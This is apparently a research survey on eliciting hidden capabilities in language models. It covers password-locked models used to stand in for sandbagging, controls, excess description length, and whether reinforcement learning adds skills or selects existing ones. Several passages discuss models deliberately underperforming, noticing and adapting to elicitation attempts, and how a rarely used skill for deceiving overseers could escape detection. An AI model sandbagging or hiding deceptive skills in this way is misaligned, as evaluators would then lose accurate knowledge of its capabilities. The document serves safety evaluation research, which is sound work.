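The experiments so far all concern models with a hidden skill. An evaluator also needs to know how models without one respond to the same elicitation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using password locks as a stand-in for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

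A red team from the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two hid skills and three were decoys, two of which had strange habits meant to arouse suspicion. A separate blue team had to work out which models hid skills. To count as hiding a skill, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it, and the password couldn't contain any help with the task.

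After 160 hours without permission to train the models, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. Prompting misled it because many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the decoys' scores as much as those of the models with hidden skills. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it got two right.

Training still recovered the skills very well. For each test, the researchers fine-tuned a model repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model, then kept the version that improved most. One model, Cedar, had learned to imitate a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks. After this training, it always did better than it had with its password.

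The other model with a hidden skill, Oak, underperformed only on cybersecurity puzzles. The blue team ran out of time to train it on one of these puzzles. When the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by about 35 points, while Oak's password raised it by only 13 points.

The lock can't account for the other 22 points or so. The example may have taught Oak something about the puzzles. It may have brought out an ability that the password didn't unlock, since the model Oak was made from may not have been performing at its best either. Or it may have repaired damage done while the red team was building Oak, which scored eight points below the original model on one reasoning test even though it wasn't meant to underperform there. Keeping the best version after training would also inflate the score. So the researchers couldn't tell from the rise how much skill they had hidden, even though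 they had hidden it themselves.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for other reasons. A locked model underperforms automatically because it was trained to. A model that reasons about when to underperform might notice an elicitation attempt and adapt to it. But it might have to do that reasoning in writing, which would make it easier to catch.

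Greenblatt and colleagues raise a related concern. They trained their strong models to be good at each task before hiding the skill, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. Their weak models had also practised imitating the strong ones, which helped reinforcement learning get started. It might not have that help with a natural hidden skill.

### The missing control

Locked-model experiments show that a small intervention can reveal a skill the model already has. But to conclude that a skill was already present because it appeared after a small intervention, we also need to know how often the same intervention produces that skill in models that never had it.

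Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes an unfamiliar model on a few examples and its score jumps. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the skill was present, after the jump = odds before × P(jump | present) / P(jump | absent)

Experiments with locked models estimate P(jump | present), which is often high for fine-tuning on good examples. Suppose it is 95% and the evaluator starts with even odds. After a jump, the probability that the model had the skill is about 90% if only 10% of models without it would jump, but only about 58% if 70% of them would. The locked-model experiments would give the same results in both cases.

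To get the other number, a control experiment would apply the same elicitation to a model that never had the skill but otherwise matches the locked model as closely as possible. If the locked model recovers the skill after one example and the control model learns nothing, the example revealed the skill. If both improve equally, we can't tell from the experiment whether the example revealed the skill or taught it.

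Taylor and colleagues come close to this by training their decoys the same way as the models with hidden skills. One decoy gained ten points on hard science questions. The smaller model that Cedar had learned to imitate, which wasn't hiding anything, gained ten points on some of the reasoning tasks. It gained as much on those tasks when its only training example came from a programming test, so improvement that spreads to other tasks doesn't show that a model was hiding a skill either.

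But this is only a partial control, because a decoy with no lock could still have the skill. When the science score rose by ten points, the training may have brought out knowledge that the decoy had but wasn't using. The result shows that a rise doesn't prove a model was sandbagging, but it doesn't show how often training gives a model an entirely new skill.

One task in the study clearly shows teaching. Most of the models scored nearly perfectly at tic-tac-toe after seeing one successful game. The computer opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could get the same result every time by repeating the moves from the example. The earlier argument that a single example is too small to teach a skill therefore works only if the test problems differ enough from the example, as when a model sees one program and must write hundreds of others.

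The most informative comparison here is between Cedar and the small model it imitated. Before training, the two behaved alike on many tasks, but Cedar's lock hid the abilities of a much larger model. Across the tests, Cedar's gains from training matched the amount of hidden ability fairly closely, which is good evidence that most of its improvement was recovery. The difference in size makes the small model a weaker control, because a larger network may also learn new things faster from the same example.

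Jang and colleagues likewise applied their reinforcement learning to models without a lock, to check that the training worked. Those models improved, which is good evidence that it did, but doesn't show whether they gained new skill or used skill they already had. Jang and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could distinguish inability from deliberate underperformance, using several smaller models that were bad at the tasks for ordinary reasons. Applying the same elicitation to those models would have come nearer to the missing control.

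The toy task in Greenblatt and colleagues' paper would suit the full version. Its functions are arbitrary, so a model can't compute one it has never seen. A researcher could train one model on all 32 functions and lock half of them, train an identical model on only the other half, and then give both the same examples of the locked functions. Comparing how many examples each model needed would measure the difference between recovering a skill and learning it.

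It is much harder to be sure that the control model lacks a realistic skill. Removing every relevant document from a large model's training data would be expensive, and the model might still assemble the skill from other things it had learned. Subversion is especially difficult to rule out because it draws on so many ordinary abilities. The control model needs those abilities to be a good match for the model under test, but they might already make it capable of subversion.

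## Does the amount of training needed show whether a skill was taught?

Researchers often conclude that a model already had a skill when very little training brings it out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws this conclusion about a model that became good at hard reasoning problems after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. It argues that the model had learned to reason during pretraining on trillions of tokens, and that the examples only got it to write its reasoning out.

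This may be right, but the number of examples is a crude measure, because a long worked solution contains far more information than a one-letter answer.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the amount of training in bits of information. They argue that eliciting a skill takes far fewer bits than teaching one.

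### Counting the bits a model absorbs

A language model gives every possible answer a probability. If it gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, its loss on that answer is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. The loss is 1 bit if *p* is 50%, 2 bits if *p* is 25%, and close to 0 if *p* is close to 100%.

The loss is also the length of the message needed to send the correct answer in an efficient code based on the model's predictions. Such a code uses short messages for likely answers and long ones for unlikely answers, much as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E. If the model gives the correct answer probability *p*, the message takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits.

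Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers, called labels. She sends Bob the first label in a code based on the model's predictions. Both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies remain identical. Then she sends the second label in a code based on the updated model, and so on.

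At the end, Bob can make an exact copy of Alice's trained model, although she never sent him any weights. The number of bits she sent is the sum of the model's losses on the labels. Each loss is measured before the model trains on that label, because afterward the model could have a low loss just by remembering the label.

Some of those bits went on things the model never learned to predict. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what it would cost to send the same number of new labels using the finished model. The difference is the excess description length, or EDL:

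EDL = (sum of the losses before each update) − *n* × (final test loss)

Here *n* is the number of labels, and the final test loss is the finished model's average loss on questions it hasn't trained on. The same quantity can be written as a sum over labels:

EDL = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [ℓ(θ<sub>*i*−1</sub>; *x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) − L<sub>test</sub>(θ*)]

ℓ(θ<sub>*i*−1</sub>; *x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*) is the loss on label *y<sub>i</sub>* for question *x<sub>i</sub>*, using the weights just before the model trains on that label, and θ* stands for the final weights. Each label therefore adds its loss at that moment minus the final model's average loss. Training may continue for many more passes through the data, but the sum includes only the first pass.

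Suppose two models each train on eight multiple-choice questions with four options. Both start by guessing, which gives a loss of 2 bits, and finish with a test loss of 0.3 bits, about what a model would get by giving every correct answer a probability of 81%.

| Label | Quick learner's loss | Excess over 0.3 | Slow learner's loss | Excess over 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
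| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.2 | **1.8** | 10.4 | **8.0** |

The quick learner's EDL is 4.2 − 8 × 0.3 = 1.8 bits, and the slow learner's is 10.4 − 8 × 0.3 = 8.0 bits. An evaluator who compared only the scores before and after training would find no difference between the two. On Donoway and colleagues' account, the quick learner probably had the skill already and needed one label to identify the task, while the slow learner had to learn the skill. In practice, eight labels would be too few to say this with any confidence. The relative uncertainty in EDL per example shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

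### How one label can unlock a skill

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show how EDL behaves. In one, every label is a coin flip. The model's loss is 1 bit per label before training and 1 bit per new label afterwards, so EDL is zero. The model may memorize the whole training set, but that doesn't help it predict new labels. If memorizing makes it overconfident about new labels, its test loss goes up and EDL can become negative.

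Another toy model concerns a single decisive example. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives "yes" on a certain yes-or-no question. If the label is "yes", the model gave it a probability of one in eight, so the loss is 3 bits. This label identifies the right rule. If the model can then predict every later answer, its EDL is also 3 bits. The EDL from a single yes-or-no label can exceed one bit because that limit applies only to the average.

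For a pretrained model, the rules might be different ways of reading a question. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can give all three answers needs only one example to learn which one the trainer wants, and can then apply that reading to thousands of other questions. The example adds a few bits of information to a skill the model already has.

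(Their formal statement of this result is less general than it looks. It describes one label adding fewer bits to EDL than it removes from the model's uncertainty about the rules. But the conditions it gives can hold together only if there are as many possible labels as rules, and then the two amounts are equal.)

### What happens as the dataset grows

A single EDL figure is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes with the size of the training set. They expect it to fall throughout when training elicits a skill the model already has, because most of the improvement comes from the first few examples. It may rise before it falls when training teaches a new skill.

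To see why it might rise, suppose a task requires *K* unrelated facts. Each question tests one fact at random, and the model learns a fact completely from one example. If knowing a fact lowers the loss on its questions by Δ bits, then

EDL per example ≈ (*K*Δ / *n*) × [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) e<sup>−*n*/*K*</sup>]

With 100 facts worth 2 bits each, this gives:

| Examples | Total EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
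|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.36 |
| 180 | 107 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 182 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |

After ten examples, the model has learned about ten of the facts, but a new question will usually be about one of the other ninety. Its test loss has hardly changed, so EDL is very small. As the model learns more facts, each learned fact helps on more of the questions used for comparison, and EDL per example rises, peaking at about 1.8 examples per fact. After that, most new examples repeat facts the model has already learned.

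An evaluator who started at 400 examples would see only the falling part of this curve and could mistake teaching for elicitation. If the task had five facts instead of 100, the peak would come after about nine examples. A curve that falls throughout is therefore much better evidence of elicitation if it includes very small datasets.

Learning the format of an answer can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a model has to begin every answer with "The answer is", and learning this accounts for 20 bits in total. That adds 2 bits per example in a dataset of ten but only 0.2 in a dataset of a hundred. EDL per example can therefore fall at first even when the model is about to learn something new. In Donoway and colleagues' more detailed derivation, EDL per example also rises while the model is learning the format, and falls only once the model has learned it. If the model learns the format within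 two or three examples, an evaluator may not notice the rise.

One recommendation is to score only the part of the output that contains the answer. An evaluator can also teach the model the format beforehand, for instance by putting a few examples in the prompt.

### Changing a hundred numbers

Experimenters can also limit the amount of information directly, by letting training change only a few of a model's weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, did this with weights chosen at random. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. For example, if the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 50%. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of weights.

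At 16 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. It would be very hard to fit a new ability to reason about science into 200 bytes, so these results are good evidence that the pretrained models already had much of what they needed. The rest of the gap may be latent skill that is harder to elicit, or skill that full fine-tuning taught the model. The paper claims only "a potential route" to telling elicitation from teaching.

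The number of weights needed also depends on the training method. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with eight billion weights to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Fine-tuning on worked examples required changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

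Worked examples probably take up more room in the weights than rewards do because they contain much more extra material, such as the writer's choice of words. This is more likely than the model already having the skill when the trainer used rewards but lacking it when the trainer used worked examples. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) cites an estimate that reinforcement learning provides only a few bits per attempt. It also notes that a small set of trained numbers affects the output only through the rest of the network, which limits what those numbers can change.

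Harder tasks may also need more trained numbers. In *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026), a small image classifier needed more of them to sort pictures into 100 categories than into ten, although the network was almost the same size in both cases. The paper warns against applying its results to large language models without further experiments. Still, a red team could need to change more weights for sabotage than for arithmetic because sabotage is more complicated, even if the model already had both skills.

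### Giving a model the skill beforehand

The best way to find out whether the amount of training needed reflects prior knowledge is to vary the prior knowledge and keep everything else the same. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) did a version of this with small models that learned to count symbols. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate, which moves the weights only slightly at each step, was enough to teach a model the new task when its earlier training had given it a strongly relevant ability, but not when the ability was only weakly relevant.

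*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) is the main experimental test of EDL. It tests several model families on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level, and that in many cases a few bits from a single example are enough to reach a large part of a model's maximum performance.

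Donoway and colleagues previewed experimental results in January 2026. The models they list are versions of Llama 3 with one to eight billion weights, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. On arithmetic and reasoning tasks, EDL per token fell steadily as the datasets grew when they were eliciting a skill, but rose at first when they were teaching one. When they shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to almost zero, as the coin-flip model predicts.

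In the most informative experiment, researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. Teaching the skill first cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation.

This comparison of learning with and without the relevant knowledge is close to the control that the experiments with hidden skills lacked. It shows that prior knowledge can have a large effect on EDL. But a measurement of 500 bits on an unfamiliar model doesn't show whether a skill was latent or new unless the evaluator knows roughly how many bits that skill takes in each case.

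The preview also reports how much information LoRA adapters can absorb. An adapter is a small set of trainable numbers that a developer adds to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Adapters began to do significantly worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable number for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with a million trainable numbers, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching.

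I find this result puzzling. If an adapter can absorb a million bits when it is learning something new, lack of storage can't explain why it struggles at 100,000 when the model already has the skill. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for these thresholds is an open question. Until someone explains the thresholds, using them to classify an unfamiliar skill would be risky.

### A slow learner may just have a poor teacher

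EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data. Donoway and colleagues prove this with an example of two training runs that differ only in learning rate. When the rate is ten times lower, the losses fall more slowly, so their sum is larger. If both runs reach the same test loss, the slower one has the higher EDL.

The slow learner in the table could therefore be the same model as the quick learner, trained more cautiously. Its losses would still add up to 8.0 bits of EDL, and an evaluator might report that the training had taught it the skill.

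Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence useful because some methods extract information from data more efficiently than others. They advise evaluators to use the same algorithm for every comparison. That helps when comparing two tasks on one model, but a learning rate that works well for one model may work badly for another. The training method can also matter a great deal. When Niyigaba and colleagues compared ways of recovering a suppressed skill from a Mistral model, training selected attention heads on four examples worked better than full fine-tuning on sixteen.

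An evaluator could reduce this problem by trying many training methods and reporting the lowest EDL among those that led to good performance. That figure would be only an upper limit on the bits needed to bring out the skill, because an untried method might need fewer. Evaluators have the same difficulty with prompts.

### Something can be both small and new

We couldn't determine from even a perfect measurement of EDL whether the model had the whole skill beforehand. Suppose the answer to every question is the same random six-digit code, which the model has never seen. The first label takes about 20 bits to encode, because there are a million possible codes. If the model learns the code immediately, later labels take no bits. Total EDL then stays at about 20 bits however large the dataset is, so EDL per example falls as the dataset grows. Elicitation produces the same pattern, but here the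 model learned the code from training. Something similar can happen when a model copies the moves from one winning game of tic-tac-toe.

A defender of EDL could reply that 20 bits is very little, and that an evaluator should care how little was missing. Donoway and colleagues make a similar argument about safety. If two models end up equally capable after the same amount of computing, they say, it still matters whether that took a small dataset or a large one, because a small one is easier to get. I think this is the best use of the measure. A low EDL shows that someone could bring out the skill easily, whether or not part of it was new.

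But it doesn't show that the missing part was unimportant. In the chess puzzle, if the position has 30 legal moves, revealing the right first move conveys at most about 5 bits of information, even if finding that move was the only hard part.

The number of bits does indicate how likely a model is to succeed by luck. A model guessing at random would find the right move about once in 30 attempts and the six-digit code about once in a million. So a model might come up with a hint worth only a few bits unaided, given enough attempts. A rival test, pass@k, measures this more directly, as the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

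### Measuring prompts as well as training

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for fine-tuning on labelled examples, and say that extending it to reinforcement learning would take more work. It doesn't cover a scratchpad, a tool or a supplied plan, none of which changes the weights. We could perhaps adapt it to examples in a prompt, by measuring the model's loss on each example before adding it to the prompt. That wouldn't work for a scratchpad or a calculator, because neither supplies labelled examples.

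Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a broader measure. The hypothesis in their title is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in its first stage of training, and that later training mostly teaches it which style or format to use. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score:

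C(T<sub>δ</sub> | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on task T, with access to weights θ, is at least δ }

A program here is everything someone has to add to the model, such as a prompt, training examples, changes to the weights, and the code that uses them. The paper also defines the amount of information the model contains about the task as the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model minus the length of the shortest one that does it with the model.

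No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so they look for short programs that work, each of which gives an upper bound on the shortest length. They measure length in Python, excluding standard libraries. Using a different programming language would change the shortest length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a program of a million bits but could matter for one of fifty bits.

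They tested this on mathematics, translation and instruction following, using one SmolLM3 model and two Olmo3 models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Programs of about 151 kilobytes, the size of an ordinary image file, were enough for strong performance on some tasks.

But in some of these experiments, the models had already had further training. Reaching the highest scores typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes with the pretrained models alone, and far shorter programs with the further-trained versions. A megabyte is roughly the text of two novels, and a gigabyte is a thousand times that, so the long programs could contain a lot that the pretrained models hadn't already learned. They could also be an inefficient way of getting at what those models already knew. The lengths are upper bounds, so they are compatible with both explanations.

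Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't think there is a principled cutoff for how short a program must be to count as superficial, so they report the trade-off between program length and performance. I think evaluators should do the same with EDL. Reporting that a model needed about 300 bits to reach 80% is more informative than calling the skill latent, as long as the evaluator also reports the training method.

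The measure used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues would let a red team compare a supplied plan with fine-tuning on the same scale. A 500-word plan is about 3 kilobytes of plain text, far shorter than the 151-kilobyte programs. But the measure includes only the length of the finished program, not the work that went into finding it. If a red team spent a month developing a one-page plan, the measure would include the length of the page but not the month of work.

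### Could we measure sabotage this way?

No one appears to have published an EDL measurement for a sabotage skill. The tasks named in *Bits That Count* don't involve sabotage or evading oversight, and neither do Vergara-Browne and colleagues' three tasks.

A fall in training loss is weaker evidence of skill in a sabotage evaluation than in arithmetic. Each arithmetic question has one correct answer, so a model that predicts the answer well can do the task, but there may be many ways to succeed in a sabotage evaluation. If a red team fine-tuned a model on records of successful attempts, the model's loss would fall partly because it had learned how those records were worded. It might get good at predicting such records without getting better at avoiding detection, since whether an attempt succeeds also depends on the monitor.

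Safety training complicates this test further, because a model that usually refuses to do anything harmful will at first have a high loss on examples of harmful behavior, whether or not it has the skill. The first few examples may mostly teach it to stop refusing. EDL per example would then fall early on, as it does when a model learns a format, and an evaluator could mistake the change in the model's tendency to refuse for evidence about its capability. One solution is to use a harmless task that requires the same skill, so that the model has no reason to refuse.

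Averaging can also hide a skill that is rarely needed. Donoway and colleagues show that learning a rule that matters on only a small fraction of inputs adds proportionally little to EDL. If an ability saves 2 bits on each question where it helps, but helps on only 1% of questions, it lowers the average loss by 0.02 bits. A model that needed to deceive its overseers only rarely could therefore acquire an important skill with little effect on EDL measured across its ordinary work. To detect that skill, the test questions would have to concentrate on the occasions when deception is needed.

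Researchers would find it easier to start with a component of subversion that has clear answers, such as predicting whether a reader will notice a harmless change to a document. They could teach that skill to one copy of a model, leave another copy alone, and measure how much information each needs to do well on a related task. If the untaught copy needed hardly any more than the taught one, it probably had most of the skill already. Researchers would still have to find out whether the model can combine that skill with planning and programming to complete a whole task.

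## Does optimizing for success add skills or select existing ones?

Fine-tuning on worked examples can supply a model with a new skill through the examples themselves. Reinforcement learning only rewards or penalizes the model's own attempts, so the source of a new skill is less obvious. Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce its existing good solutions more often. Others have used it to train models to do tasks that the same models had failed in more than a hundred attempts.

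Red teams use this kind of training too, but most evidence about its effects comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

### How a reward changes a model

Researchers call training on such tasks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether each attempt is right, for example by comparing the final number with a known answer or running the model's code on test cases.

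In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The trainer then works out how each attempt compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

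At any one step, this method seems able to strengthen only solutions the model already produces occasionally. A whole training run isn't necessarily limited to solutions the original model produced, because success on one problem may change how the model approaches others, and the attempts at step 500 come from a model that training has already changed 499 times.

### Giving the model more than one try

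If a model rarely shows a skill, a test with one attempt per problem will usually miss it. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, is less likely to miss it. For independent attempts with a success rate of *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

At a success rate of 2%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of including at least one success.

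On a test with many problems, researchers average pass@k over the problems, so one model can score higher than another with one attempt per problem but lower with many. Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves six of them on 90% of attempts and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
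|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 60% |

The trained model looks more than ten times as good as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model solves far more of the problems when each gets 64. In this example, training made some existing solutions reliable and caused the model to lose others.

### Evidence that training selects

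Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With one attempt per problem, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on mathematics, programming and problems involving images, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

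In one training run, the success rate for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, a base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version solved.

Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions by measuring the probability the base model assigned to them. The base model assigned them about the same probability as its own more typical solutions. This supports the view that training selects existing skills, though they ran the test on only two problems.

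The study also tested a model trained by distillation, which means it learned from long solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. This shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in what a model solves.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They then gave the original model 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved all 29.

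The untrained model succeeded on 23.5% of its attempts at these problems and solved about 91% of them within 16 attempts. It had failed the original test because that test scored only one answer per problem, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. An evaluator relying on that test would have credited training with 29 new solutions.

In another small model, much of the early improvement came from formatting. The grader required a marker around the final answer, and brief training raised the share of answers with the marker from about 9% to 53%. Accuracy under this grader rose from 5% to 17.5%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. But when Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%. So longer training seems to have modestly improved the reasoning too.

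### Evidence that training adds

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wanted a task that a model couldn't have seen before. They took an old computer game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the colors on their tapes, invented a programming language for the machines, and wrote new puzzles. A Qwen3 model with four billion weights made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles and solved none.

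Rewarding only complete solutions didn't improve the model, as the advantage formula predicts. So the researchers rewarded it for the fraction of test cases its program passed. After this stage, the model still produced complete solutions very rarely, but often enough to learn from them. The researchers then went back to rewarding only complete solutions. Little seemed to change for about 450 steps, but then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the test puzzles.

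The untrained model may already have had the skill. If it failed 12,800 times in a row, its average success rate was probably below about one in 4,000, but it could still have been one in 100,000. With the researchers' default settings, the model makes 768 attempts per training step, or about 345,000 in 450 steps, so training can find solutions that are much too rare for an evaluator to notice.

Partial credit also gave the model information that a pass or fail grade would not have. Whether or not we call the result a new skill, the model went from practically never solving these puzzles to almost always solving them. In a wider set of programming tasks, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could often handle harder versions and new combinations of what they had learned, but did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

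The evidence from longer tasks is harder to interpret. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks AI Research trained the model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching collections of documents. On a biomedical report-writing task, the better of two attempts by the model after three rounds of training scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model.

On another search task, the researchers looked at questions that they had left out of the training and that the untrained model had failed 16 times. After training, the model solved 37.2% of them at least once in 16 attempts. They regard this as direct evidence that training expanded what the model could do.

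But failing a question 16 times doesn't show that the untrained model can't answer it. If the model's success rate on each of these questions was about 3%, another 16 attempts would have produced at least one success on about 37% of them. The researchers would need to repeat the test on the untrained model to rule this out.

Another result in *KARL* is more persuasive. The model regularly had to summarize its earlier searches to avoid running out of room in its prompt. When the trained model wrote the summaries while the untrained model did the searching, the score rose from 44% to 54%. Training had made the model better at deciding which information to keep. It may have started with some of that ability, but luckier searches are unlikely to explain the gain.

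Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined reinforcement learning with a small amount of teaching. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones barely within or just beyond its reach. They chose 20 of these, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the process for three rounds.

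Across five models, reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 on mathematics by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. With the teacher's solutions, models could solve more problems within 256 attempts, but the gain can't be attributed to rewards alone, because those solutions may have supplied new ways of reasoning.

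### Why both groups can be right

In most of these experiments, the researchers don't know exactly what the base model learned before reinforcement learning began. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. They controlled how many operations each problem needed, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

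In the first stage of training, the models saw problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning then improved their single-attempt success rate on problems of this length, but didn't improve pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds. This was true whichever problems the researchers used for reinforcement learning. The result fits the view that optimizing for success selects existing skills.

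The results differed on longer problems. The base models could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations. Reinforcement learning on these raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base models hardly ever solved. Training on problems that were already familiar or much too hard didn't produce the same gains.

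Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds capability when two conditions hold. The model must not have seen much of the task in earlier training, and the problems must be at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but can occasionally succeed. Ordinary mathematics and programming benchmarks often don't meet the first condition, which would explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion of capability.

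The model also needs some relevant early training to build on. In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of that training consisted of simple problems set in a particular kind of story. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's arithmetic to that kind of story when these problems made up 1% of its early training, but not when they made up 0.1% or less.

The disagreement may also have an arithmetic explanation. Suppose a task succeeds only if every step in a chain goes right, and training raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 95%.

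| Steps in the task | One attempt before training | 128 attempts before training | One attempt after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 98% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 36% |

The model improves by exactly the same amount at every step. Training looks like selection on the five-step task, because the base model nearly always finds a solution in 128 attempts, but it looks like a new capability on the 20-step task, because the base model almost never finds one. Both descriptions can be right, because the base model already had a fair chance of doing each step but almost never completed the long task.

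The table is only an illustration, because real steps are rarely independent or equally difficult. Still, it fits the arithmetic experiment, where longer problems needed more of the same kinds of operations. It also gives us a reason to expect what look like new capabilities on long tasks, even if training teaches no new kind of step.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher because it finishes more of its answers. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the improvement in single-attempt scores into three parts:

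- *Finishing* is the change from completing more answers within the limit.
- *Reliability* is the change from being right more often once an answer is complete.
- *Reach* is the trained model's score on problems that the base model finished and got wrong eight times out of eight, minus the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

The subtraction in the last part matters because either model may fail eight times by bad luck.

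For example, suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, scoring 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, scoring 49.5%. If reach is zero, finishing accounts for (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.55, or 16.5 points, and reliability accounts for 0.60 × (0.55 − 0.50), or 3 points. Most of the 19.5-point gain would therefore come from finishing more answers.

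Yang applied this method to 20 publicly released models and the base models they were trained from. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. The base models had needed more room, and they reached 80% when they could write up to 64,000 tokens.

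Where the base models already finished nearly all their answers, most of the gain was in reliability. The gain in reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Apparent new solutions also tended not to hold up when checked. Yang examined 121 cases where only the trained model had solved a physics problem within a limit of 16,000 tokens. The base model solved 87 of them when given 56 more attempts at each. Another 22 stopped being exclusive to the trained model when both models answered again. In nine, the two models' answers differed only in how they were written, and the remaining three showed a real difference in physics.

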